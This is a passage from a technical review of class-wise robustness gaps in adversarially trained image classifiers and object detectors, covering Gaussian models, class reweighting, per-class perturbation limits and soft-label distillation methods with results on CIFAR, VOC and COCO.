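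Li and colleagues retrained CWAT only on VOC and reported only mean scores for it, so their test can't show whether it narrows the gap between classes. Their COCO detectors all use unweighted training. Dong and colleagues list COCO scores for CWAT, but these are the same scores Chen and colleagues published in 2021, not a retest. Yet CWAT should help most on COCO, where it had its clearest lead over OWAT in 2021.

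Much of the code for a proper test already exists. Dong and colleagues' repository includes their own versions of MTD and CWAT for VOC, and the two training commands use the same configuration file and differ only in the type of attack. Someone would still have to adapt the code to COCO, add unweighted training, repeat each run a few times and save the score for each class.

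## Why adversarial training widens class gaps and why larger weights can fail

On VOC, class counts explain little of the gap between classes, and class weights in the attack hardly narrow it. Image classifiers are easier to study because researchers can choose how many images each class has. Studies of classifiers have found that adversarial training opens gaps even between classes of equal size, and that raising the weight of a rare class can hurt the common classes far more than it would in ordinary training. Researchers tested both results only on classifiers, so the results may not apply to detectors in the same way.

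### Gaps between classes of equal size

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on it both normally and with PGD-based adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8.

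| Class | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Points lost | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 2.9 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 5.2 | 57.7 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 7.7 | 55.1 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 4.6 | 53.0 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 7.5 | 48.5 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 16.9 | 31.6 |
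| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.3 |

On clean images, adversarial training raises the standard deviation of accuracy across classes from 2.8 to 9.2 points. Under attack, the standard deviation is 15.6 points, close to the 14.7 points in AP for the MTD-trained detector on VOC. The comparison is rough because accuracy and AP are different measures, but it shows that a gap of this size can arise even when every class has the same number of examples.

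Cats and dogs, which are hard for the ordinary network, lose a lot. Deer are an exception, since they are about as easy as birds and frogs for the ordinary network but rank second from last under attack, much like cows on VOC. As on VOC, the robust network's own clean scores predict its scores under attack better than the ordinary network's clean scores do (correlation 0.95 against 0.87, though with only ten classes).

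Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, the house-number dataset SVHN and a different perturbation limit, and also with randomized smoothing, a defence that doesn't train on PGD attacks. The gap is therefore probably not specific to one training setup.

### Why the boundary moves towards the harder class

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a model of two equally common classes. An example has $d$ features, and each class forms a Gaussian cloud around its own centre:

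$$x \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal{N}(\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{hard class}\\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I) & \text{easy class}\end{cases}\qquad \theta=(\eta,\dots,\eta),\quad K>1$$

The hard class is hard because its cloud is $K$ times as wide, so more of it spills over to the other side. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. All features are equally informative, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weight. It adds them up, adds a constant $b$, and predicts the hard class if the result is positive. Only $b$ is left to choose.
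2. Ordinary training places the boundary where the two clouds are equally dense. Over a common denominator, this gives
$$b_{nat}=g(\eta)=\frac{(K^2+1)\,d\eta-2K\sqrt{(d\eta)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(K^2-1)\,d\sigma^2\ln K}}{K^2-1}$$
3. An attacker with a budget $\epsilon<\eta$ shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ towards the other class. The clouds move closer together but keep their widths. Adversarial training therefore solves the original problem with $\eta-\epsilon$ in place of $\eta$, so $b_{rob}=g(\eta-\epsilon)$.
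4. The function $g$ rises with $\eta$, with a slope of at least $d(K-1)/(K+1)$. It follows that $b_{rob}<b_{nat}$, and the robust classifier predicts the easy class more often.

The last step makes sense because the easy class's narrow cloud is much denser near its centre. As the clouds move together and overlap more, assigning more of the overlap to the easy class prevents more errors than it causes.

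With one feature, $\sigma=1$, $K=2$, $\eta=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the boundary moves from −0.34 to +0.24, towards the centre of the hard class at +2. The error rates in per cent are:

| Training | Easy, clean | Hard, clean | Easy, attacked | Hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 |

In this example, ordinary training leaves the two classes almost equally robust, and adversarial training creates the gap. It lowers the mean error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, as its objective requires, but it raises the error on the hard class.

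The model assumes the difference in difficulty. If both clouds have the same width, the boundary stays in the middle whatever the attack budget. The model also predicts that accuracy on clean images rises for the easy class, but it fell for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. To correct this prediction, Xu and colleagues add many weak features whose class averages differ so little that an attacker can reverse the difference. An adversarially trained classifier can't rely on these features, which lowers its accuracy on both classes.

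### Later measurements of the gap

The gap persists on a much larger dataset. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with a budget of about 8. Adversarial training raised the standard deviation of clean error across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 points. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it rose from 4.7 to 15.8 points, but it started low because the network failed on nearly everything before adversarial training, with a mean error of 94%. The clean comparison is fairer, and it shows a real but modest increase.

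*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, most from 2019 to 2021. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four. The scores are guaranteed lower bounds computed from the network's confidence, not measurements of accuracy under attack, but the same two classes were weakest across quite different training methods.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the range between the best and worst class, which tends to grow when all scores grow. But their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, is mostly lower for more robust models. It is 0.11 for the model with the highest mean score and 0.33 for one of the weakest.

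Xu and colleagues' Gaussian model predicts that training with a larger budget widens the gap. *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, an undated student report by Ahn, found this on CIFAR-100 for budgets from 1 to 16, but attributes much of it to overfitting. One network resisted attacks on over 80% of the fox images in its training set but on none in the test set. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the training attack was probably weaker than the test attack. Still, the Gaussian model can't represent overfitting, because it assumes unlimited data.

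### Rare classes and poor separation

Unequal class counts add a separate problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, use two Gaussian clouds of equal width, with centres at $\pm\eta$ in each feature. The common class, +1, has $K$ times as many examples as the rare class, −1, so $K$ now stands for imbalance and no longer for width. They define separability as $S=\eta/\sigma^2$, which is high when the centres are far apart or the clouds narrow. Training multiplies the rare class's loss by a weight $\rho$. With one feature, the best boundary lies at

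$$b=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\ln\frac{\rho}{K}$$

Without extra weight ($\rho=1$) the boundary lies on the rare class's side, and the worse the separation, the further it moves. At $\rho=K$ it returns to the middle. (For several features, the printed formula has an extra factor of $d$, apparently a slip in the proof.)

Let $e_{-}$ and $e_{+}$ be the error rates of the rare and common classes. Both theorems compare a well-separated dataset, $D_1$, with a poorly separated one, $D_2$, and assume that $K$ is large enough.

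Theorem 3.1 states that, without reweighting, the gap between the classes is larger when separation is poor:

$$e_{-}(D_1)-e_{+}(D_1) < e_{-}(D_2)-e_{+}(D_2)$$

Theorem 3.2 states that raising the rare class's weight from 1 to $K$ then also costs the common class more:

$$e_{+}^{\rho=K}(D_1)-e_{+}^{\rho=1}(D_1) < e_{+}^{\rho=K}(D_2)-e_{+}^{\rho=1}(D_2)$$

Take $K=100$ and $\sigma=1$, with $\eta=2$ for the well-separated dataset and $\eta=1$ for the poorly separated one. The error rates in per cent are:

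| Weight on rare class | Well separated: rare | Well separated: common | Poorly separated: rare | Poorly separated: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 0.08 | 90.4 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Raising the rare class's weight from 1 to 100 lowers the common class's accuracy by 2.2 points when the classes are well separated and by 15.8 points when they are poorly separated. Theorem 3.2 covers only this drop. In the poorly separated case, the rare class gains 74.5 points, so reweighting is clearly worthwhile if both classes count equally, as they do in mAP. It looks like a failure only if every example counts equally, because the overall error on data with the same 100-to-1 imbalance would rise from 0.9% to 15.9%.

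Neither theorem includes a perturbation, so Wang and colleagues connect them to adversarial training with plots of the networks' internal features. In these plots, the classes mix much more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Xu and colleagues' third step makes the connection more directly. A perturbation of 1 moves the class centres from ±2 to ±1, which turns the well-separated example into the poorly separated one.

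Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, put imbalance and perturbation into one model. With $n$ features of unit variance and $r$ times as many examples in the common class, the rare class's error under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right)\ \text{and}\ \ \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$$

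for ordinary and adversarial training respectively, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $n=1$, $\eta=2$, $\epsilon=1$ and $r=100$, these come to 56.0% and 90.4%. Adversarial training therefore makes the rare class *less* robust than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues observed the same reversal on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, under a weak attack with a budget of 2.

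Adversarial training also widens the gap between classes by giving up weak features. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 4 strong features, 48 weak ones, and a common class only about seven times as large as the rare one. With ordinary training, the classifier gets fewer than 0.1% of clean examples wrong in each class. The best robust classifier drops the weak features and gets half of the rare class wrong. Hu and colleagues also found that imbalance plays a very different role when the data have more extreme outliers than a Gaussian distribution, so the size of these effects may not transfer to real images.

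### Reweighting experiments

In the experiment closest to the theorems, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses, and multiplied the loss on horses by weights from 1 to 200. With ordinary training, larger weights raised accuracy on horses and lowered it only a little on cats. With adversarial training, increasing the weight from 1 to 150 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 50% on horses and lowered it from 100% to about 50% on cats.

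Random guessing between two classes would also get 50% on each. The network at first classified every image as a cat, and the larger weight only changed how often it predicted "horse". Fifty photographs were apparently too few for it to learn to recognise horses in attacked images, and no weight can make up for that. This is much worse than the Gaussian example, where both classes reach 84%.

Reweighting looks better in results on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Wang and colleagues made five classes rare, with either an abrupt drop or a gradual decline in class size, and set the weights from the class counts (about 78 for an abrupt drop to 100 times fewer images). The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, without and with reweighting. The figures for the common classes are calculated from the other two, which is possible because the test set is balanced.

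| Training set | Rare classes | Common classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, 10 to 1 | 14.2 → 42.2 | 59.7 → 40.5 | 37.0 → 41.3 |
| Gradual, 10 to 1 | 26.8 → 41.7 | 49.1 → 40.4 | 37.9 → 41.0 |
| Abrupt, 100 to 1 | 1.6 → 10.3 | 59.2 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 25.6 |
| Gradual, 100 to 1 | 6.2 → 26.5 | 47.7 → 31.5 | 26.9 → 29.0 |

The common classes lose 9 to 19 points in all four cases, as the theory suggests. But in three of the cases the rare classes gain more than the common classes lose, and mean accuracy goes up. Reweighting lowers the mean only in the remaining case, where five classes have 50 images each.

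Large weights can also make training unstable. When Wang and colleagues combined the same weights with focal loss in the abrupt 100-to-1 case, accuracy on the rare classes fell to zero even on clean images. On SVHN, by contrast, the weights had almost no effect. In its abrupt 100-to-1 case, accuracy under attack rose from 5.0% to 5.3% on the rare classes and stayed at about 30% overall.

Wang and colleagues cite an explanation of why weights matter so little in ordinary training. If a network can separate its training data perfectly, the boundary eventually settles in the same place regardless of the weights. Perhaps something similar happened on SVHN, but they don't test this.

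Larger weights may also fail to correct for differences in difficulty between classes. Xu and colleagues trained on balanced data and gave the deer class up to 4.5 times the weight in one part of the loss. Fewer attacks on correctly classified deer images succeeded, but the error rate on unattacked deer images rose.

### What changes in a detector

The most important difference may be that detectors are scored by AP, which depends on the order of the scores for a class. In the basic models of Xu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues, adversarial training and class weights only move the boundary. This raises or lowers all scores for a class together, which changes accuracy but not the order of the scores. A moved boundary would therefore leave a detector's AP almost unchanged, apart from side effects such as SSD's cut-off at a score of 0.01. This is an inference from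 the papers' formulas, since none of them discusses AP.

If this is right, a misplaced boundary can't be the main reason adversarial training lowers clean AP for cows on VOC so sharply. The versions with weak features can explain the drop, because losing features changes the order of the scores. Ordinary networks may recognise cows and deer largely by fine detail that an attacker can alter. By the same reasoning, a larger weight can improve AP only if it changes the features the detector learns, not just the boundary.

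In the two-class models, every mistake on one class favors the other, but a detector also has a background class and can miss a cow by classifying it as background. Misses and false detections on background caused most of the damage in Li and colleagues' tests on COCO. Background is also more common than every object class. The earlier example image has up to 204 background boxes and only two bottle boxes, an imbalance of about 100 to 1 even without counting the boxes for people. A larger weight on bottles might therefore leave detection of people unharmed and instead produce false bottle detections on background, which would lower AP for bottles.

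It therefore matters which boundary fails. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* that earlier methods for classifiers can't identify the boundaries responsible for failures on rare classes because they correct each class in isolation.

Step 3 of the derivation assumes that each example gets its own perturbation, which moves it by the full $\epsilon$ in the worst direction for that example. Of the derivation's assumptions, this one fails most clearly, because all the objects in a photograph share one perturbation. Where their gradients conflict, some objects are attacked at less than full strength.

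The Gaussian model can show what this would do. Suppose that two classes have equal widths and counts, with $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=2$, and that the training attack shifts one class by the full budget of 1 but leaves the other alone. The boundary moves half a unit towards the neglected class. When an attacker later uses the full budget on both, the neglected class has an error rate of 30.9% and the other 6.7%, compared with 15.9% each if training had attacked both equally. This supports Chen and colleagues' case for balancing the attack, although here too the only thing that changes is the boundary. (In a similar model for classifiers, *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets a separate perturbation limit for each class.)

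Overlapping objects break the models' assumption that examples are independent. A default box around a bottle in someone's hand also contains part of the person. Ten boxes on one bottle count as ten examples in the loss but don't provide the variety of ten bottles. The models also include nothing equivalent to the box-regression loss.

### What each explanation predicts for detectors

If differences in difficulty cause the gap, equally numerous classes should differ widely in robust AP, weights based on class counts should do little, and a larger training budget should widen the gap. The VOC results fit the first two predictions. Sofas and cows are about equally numerous in the 2007 images but far apart in robust AP, and CWAT barely changes the order of the classes. None of the detector studies discussed so far tested the third prediction. For this explanation to work, difficulty would have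 to mean how hard a class is to detect once the weak features are gone, because cows and buses are about equally easy for an ordinary SSD.

If rarity causes the class gaps, robust AP should rise with the number of examples. It doesn't on VOC, but the imbalance there may be too mild to show the effect, since most classes other than people are within a factor of four of each other. On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 10 to 1 was enough to do great harm, even though the rare classes still had 500 images each. Rarity should matter most on COCO, where the imbalance is far larger. There, a larger weight in the loss that updates the detector would at first raise AP for the rarest classes, such as hair driers, but would stop helping once the detector had learned all it could from so few examples.

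If common classes dominate the shared perturbation, the total number of examples matters less than which classes appear together. A class-weighted attack should help with bottles photographed with people, but not with bottles photographed alone. Applying weights only in the model update would do little for bottles photographed with people, because the attack would still barely perturb them in the training images.

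To separate some of these explanations, one could train the same detector with extra weight on cows in the attack only, in the weight update only, and in both, then record AP for cows and the numbers of missed cows and false cow detections under attack. If the extra weight only moved the boundary, the detector would miss fewer cows and report more false ones, while AP stayed about the same.

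## Class-specific weights, perturbation limits and labels, and their use in detectors

Researchers have tried to narrow the robustness gaps between classes in image classifiers by changing each class's weight in the loss, the size of its training perturbations, or the labels of its images. Some methods set these from class counts, and others from each class's robustness during training. On VOC, class counts are a poor predictor of robustness, so measuring robustness looks more promising there. The results below all come from image classifiers, and their implications for detectors are inferences from how SSD and PGD work.

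### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues propose Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which limits how far any class may fall behind the average:

$$\min_f R_{rob}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{nat}(f,i)-R_{nat}(f)\le\tau_1,\quad R_{rob}(f,i)-R_{rob}(f)\le\tau_2$$

$R_{nat}$ is the error rate on clean images and $R_{rob}$ the error rate under attack. The terms with an $i$ are for class $i$ alone, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are small tolerances, such as 5 percentage points.

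An image that the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so extra weight on a class's robust error also puts weight on its clean error. FRL splits robust error into clean error and "boundary error", the share of images that the network gets right without an attack but wrong under one. In the CIFAR-10 results from the previous section, cats need help mainly on clean images, because their clean error is 18.6 points above the mean and their boundary error is 8.8 points above it. Deer need help mainly under attack, since their clean error is 4.6 points above the mean and their boundary error is 14.8 points above it.

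FRL starts from a network that is already robust and adjusts the loss weights and perturbation limits according to each class's errors. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, use a simple weight update of this kind after each epoch:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k+\eta_w\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

Here $R_k$ is the loss of class $k$ under attack, and $\bar R$ is the mean of these losses over all classes. With the initial $\eta_w=0.05$, the weight of the class whose loss is furthest from the mean rises or falls by 0.05 per epoch, and the other weights change by less.

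### Class optimal distribution training

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, calculate the weights directly. Their method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), looks for the class weights that make the network's loss as high as possible, and then trains the network on that weighted loss. Without a restriction, all the weight would go to the worst class. CODAT therefore keeps the weights within a distance $\eta$ of equal weights, measured by the chi-squared divergence. For $K$ classes, the solution is

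$$p_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the class losses. Putting these weights back into the loss gives $\bar R+\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, so CODAT minimises the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation across classes.

If three classes have losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.5, and $\eta=0.5$, their weights are 0.12, 0.22 and 0.66. However, the formula can also give negative weights. At $\eta=0.5$, any class whose loss is more than 1.41 standard deviations below the mean gets one, and training would then make the detector worse on that class. A detector with 20 or 80 classes could easily have such a class, so setting a minimum weight would be safer.

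The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

| Training | Tested by | Clean mean | Attacked mean | Attacked worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Zhi and colleagues | 83.8 | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| FRL | Zhi and colleagues | 83.5 | 46.1 | 26.4 |
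| CODAT | Zhi and colleagues | 80.6 | 46.6 | 32.3 |
| Unweighted | Zhao and colleagues | 84.0 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| FRL | Zhao and colleagues | 82.3 | 46.5 | 28.1 |

Both methods help the worst class a lot and reduce mean accuracy under attack by at most one point. CODAT helps the worst class more but loses 3.2 points on clean images.

The gains are much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Under a 100-step PGD attack, CODAT raises accuracy on the worst class from 2% to 4%, or two more correct images out of 100. FRL leaves the worst class at 2% and lowers mean accuracy from 24.4% to 22.7%. COCO has 80 classes, so gains there may be closer to those on CIFAR-100 than to those on CIFAR-10.

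### Weighting the update in a detector

FRL and CODAT apply their weights when they update the network. In a classifier, multiplying an image's loss by a class weight can't change a PGD attack, because each image has one label and PGD's steps don't depend on the scale of the loss. CWAT, as printed, weights only the attack, so a detector could use it together with FRL or CODAT.

Weighting SSD's update by class would mean multiplying the loss of every matched box by the weight of its class. Weights based on measured robustness would be largest on VOC for classes such as potted plants, bottles, sheep and cows. Weights based on class counts would instead favour sofas, the rarest class, although sofas scored best under attack in the MTD-trained detector.

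CODAT calculates class losses from each minibatch, which is harder in detection because a batch may contain no objects of some classes. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 56 images, and sheep appear in only 2.5% of the VOC training images, so about a quarter of such batches would contain no sheep. On COCO, most batches would contain no hair drier. Training a detector this way would require a running average of each class's loss over many batches.

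Background boxes also need a weight, because raising the weight on bottles alone may cause false bottle detections. Class losses computed only from matched boxes wouldn't include these errors.

FRL's split between clean and boundary error could also be useful in a detector. In the MTD results on VOC, motorbikes fall from a clean AP of 62.4% to 28.9% under attack. Bottles fall from 19.7% to 10.6%, so most of their error is already present on clean images. Separate weights for clean and attacked images could treat these cases differently, unlike a single weight for robust loss. SSD would then also have to train on clean images, which adds computation.

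### A perturbation limit for each class

The method in *Taming the Long Tail*, called RobustLT, trains rare classes on larger perturbations and common classes on smaller ones. It is for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples. Its theory uses two Gaussian clouds of equal width $\sigma$, with $K$ times as many examples in the common class. Some features are strong enough to survive an attack on average, and others are not. The argument goes like this:

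1. As in the earlier models, a linear classifier adds up the weighted features and a constant $b$. If the training limits are large enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong ones, training shifts weight to the strong features.
2. The class that $b$ favours has the lower error rate, both on clean images and under attack. The classes are balanced when $b=0$.
3. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_r$ be the training limits for the common and rare class, $A$ the weighted average distance of the class centres from zero, and $\|w\|_1$ the sum of the feature weights. Minimising the training error gives $b=0$ when
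$$(A-\epsilon_c)^2-(A-\epsilon_r)^2=\frac{2\sigma^2\ln K}{\|w\|_1^2}$$
4. The rare class therefore needs the limit
$$\epsilon_r=A-\sqrt{(A-\epsilon_c)^2-\frac{2\sigma^2\ln K}{\|w\|_1^2}}$$

In an example with one feature, $A=2$, $\sigma=1$, $K=2$ and an attack budget of 1, training both classes with a perturbation limit of 1 gives error rates under attack of 25.7% for the rare class and 8.9% for the common class. Limits of 1.07 for the rare class and 0.5 for the common class bring both error rates to 15.9%.

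This only works if the expression under the square root isn't negative. In the example, no pair of limits can balance the classes once the imbalance exceeds about 7 to 1. Adding features relaxes this condition because $\|w\|_1$ grows.

For more than two classes, RobustLT uses a simpler formula with the same dependence on $\ln K$:

$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}$$

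$K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, and $P(y')$ is the share of training images in class $y'$. The average limit over the training images stays at $\epsilon$. With ten classes, a gradual imbalance of 50 to 1, $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the limits range from 5.6 for the most common class to 12.9 for the rarest. The paper notes that the square root depends on the linear Gaussian model, and that only the pattern of larger limits for rarer classes should hold beyond that model.

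RobustLT also raises all limits gradually from zero. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, including those in the table below, this takes the first 80% of training. The table shows results with both changes for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, using the large network WRN-28-10 and a 20-step PGD attack with the usual budget of 8. The scores for the two most common classes can be calculated from the other two columns.

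| Training | Clean mean | Attacked mean | Eight rarer classes | Two most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 51.0 | 25.2 | 10.9 | 82.4 |
| Unweighted + RobustLT | 53.1 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 81.2 |
| Balanced softmax | 75.1 | 34.9 | 26.4 | 69.1 |
| Balanced softmax + RobustLT | 73.5 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 67.1 |

Balanced softmax corrects for unequal class sizes. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's size to the network's score for that class, so the network has to score rare classes higher to compensate. In this comparison, it is also combined with extra data augmentation, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

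RobustLT helps the rarer classes in both cases and also raises mean accuracy under attack, but the gain depends heavily on the network. With balanced softmax at 50 to 1, RobustLT raises the eight rarer classes from 28.6% to 36.0% on WRN-28-10, but only from 33.0% to 34.1% on ResNet-50. The smaller gain is more relevant to detectors because ResNet-50 is a common backbone for them.

### Several limits in one photograph

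A classifier can use a different limit for every image because each image has one class. A detector's perturbation covers the whole photograph, so it would need a map of limits, with one value for each pixel. PGD would then clip each pixel to its own limit. Making the map requires a mask for each object, and several decisions:

- Bounding boxes could serve as masks, but they overlap. If bottles have a limit of 12 and people a limit of 6, a bottle in someone's hand lies in both boxes. Outlines of the objects would separate the two more accurately.
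- The background needs a limit as well. A detector also uses the pixels around an object, so an attack on the bottle can work partly through the hand or the table.
- The step size should grow with the limit, as it does in RobustLT. Otherwise, the attack may not reach the larger limits in the same number of steps.

Using a single limit for the whole image, perhaps that of its least robust class, would avoid the need for masks, but the limits would then be only partly class-specific, because a person standing next to a cow would get the cow's limit too.

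Limits have an advantage over weights in the attack because a larger limit allows a stronger attack on every pixel of an object, even if it is the only object in the picture. Weights change the attack only at pixels where the objects' gradients conflict.

RobustLT's formula would be a poor choice on VOC, however, because it uses class counts. With the 2007 counts, sofas and cows would get almost the same limit, although the MTD-trained detector is far more robust on sofas. Setting the limits from measured robustness, as FRL does, would at least give them different limits.

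A larger limit can also harm the class it is meant to protect. In the linear model, training helps only while the perturbation leaves the strong features intact. Accuracy in the RobustLT experiments fell when $\alpha$ was too large. Small or blurred objects may have few strong features, so bottles and potted plants might need more training at the usual limit or a smaller one.

### Sharper labels for harder classes

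An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads some of the probability over the other classes, which usually reduces overfitting. Zhao and colleagues found that the amount of softening affects the gaps between classes. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the probability moved to the other classes for every image. When they instead moved 5% for the hard classes and 35% for the easy ones, accuracy under attack on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the mean stayed at about 52%.

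Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), gets its soft labels from a larger robust teacher network. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how soft the labels are by dividing the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives an image 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for everything else, treated as a single class. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 5 changes them to 39%, 34% and 27%.

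ABSLD starts every class at a temperature of 1 and updates it after each epoch:

$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

The temperature update is the weight update from above with the sign reversed. A class with a high loss gets a lower temperature and therefore sharper labels, which give the network a stronger training signal. If $\eta_\tau$ stays at its initial value of 0.1, the hardest class reaches the minimum temperature of 0.5 in five epochs. ABSLD keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images.

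The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, again with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8.

| Training | Attacked mean | Attacked worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal softening, no teacher | 47.2 | 18.0 |
| Softening adjusted by class, no teacher | 46.1 | 25.7 |
| Teacher, no class adjustment | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| Teacher, class weights | 50.7 | 25.4 |
| Teacher, class temperatures (ABSLD) | 50.3 | 31.0 |
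| ABSLD + class weights | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| ABSLD + class weights and limits | 49.2 | 35.0 |

With the same teacher, class temperatures raise worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lower mean accuracy by 1.0. Class weights alone do not improve worst-class accuracy here, but that method sets them by the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, and FRL's or CODAT's weights might do better. Adding class weights and perturbation limits to ABSLD brings worst-class accuracy to 35.0% and lowers mean accuracy by another point.

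The gains are again smaller with more classes. On CIFAR-100, ABSLD raises accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes from 3.7% to 5.6% but lowers mean accuracy from 26.5% to 25.4%.

SSD is well suited to learning from a teacher, because its default boxes are the same in every image of a given size. A teacher with the same boxes could provide a soft label for each box. Two-stage detectors propose different regions for each image, so the student would have to use the teacher's regions or match them to its own.

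Softer labels for people might also help rare classes. In the earlier example, 60 person boxes that each give "bottle" a probability of 2% lower the bottle score by 1.2. If the labels for people spread 20% of the probability evenly over SSD's other 20 classes on VOC (19 object classes and background), "bottle" gets 1% on each box. The person boxes then lower the bottle score by only 60 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.6, while the two bottle boxes still raise it by 1.0. But SSD keeps detections with scores of 0.01 or more, so such labels might produce many low-scoring "bottle" detections on people. Most would rank too low to affect AP much, but they could displace real objects from the 200 detections that SSD keeps.

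ABSLD would need some changes for a detector:

- As printed, the algorithm adds up each class's loss over an epoch without dividing by the number of examples. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally large. On VOC or COCO, people would have the highest total and get the sharpest labels, so a detector should use the mean loss per box.
- The background needs its own temperature. Very soft background labels would teach the detector to see faint objects everywhere.
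- Class labels don't affect the box-regression loss, so the method offers no direct protection against the localisation attack.

### When some classes have very few examples

Cho and colleagues also use a teacher, but train it on a more balanced version of the same data. With an imbalance of 50 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the rarest class has 100 images and the most common has 5,000. Cho and colleagues give the teacher 2,500 images per class by repeating images from rare classes and leaving out some from common ones. They then train the final network on the original data with balanced softmax and a second loss that pulls its output on attacked images towards the teacher's output on the clean versions.

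With a ResNet-18, this method reaches 38.9% mean accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 29.3% for unweighted adversarial training and 35.9% for balanced softmax alone. On the tail class (apparently the single rarest one), the scores are 36.9%, 1.0% and 22.0%, in the same order. These scores are from the best point in training. By the end, balanced softmax alone has fallen to 8.7% on the tail class, while the network with the balanced teacher still scores 36.2%. The teacher therefore seems to prevent much of the overfitting that repeated training on a few images would cause. Clean accuracy is also higher than with either alternative, so the method does not reduce mean accuracy here, though training the teacher takes extra time.

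Two-stage equalization training (TAET, 2025), another method for long-tailed data, first stabilises training and then evens out the classes. In the tests in *Taming the Long Tail* with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, TAET raises accuracy under attack on the eight rarer classes from 10.9% to 20.3%, but lowers it on the two most common classes from 82.4% to 57.8%. Mean accuracy under attack rises from 25.2% to 27.8%. Balanced softmax does better on both groups, with 26.4% on the rarer classes and 69.1% on the common ones. Adding RobustLT to TAET raises accuracy on the rarer classes to 24.5%.

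A balanced teacher would be harder to train for detection, because repeating a photograph to show its bottle more often also repeats the people around it. One solution is to leave some of the boxes for people out of the teacher's loss without counting them as background, since that would train the teacher to miss people. Another is to cut out rare objects and paste them into other photographs, although this varies the backgrounds without adding new kinds of bottle.

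This approach makes more sense for COCO, which has rare classes such as hair driers, than for VOC, where even the rarest class has more than 800 objects.

### Measuring robustness during training

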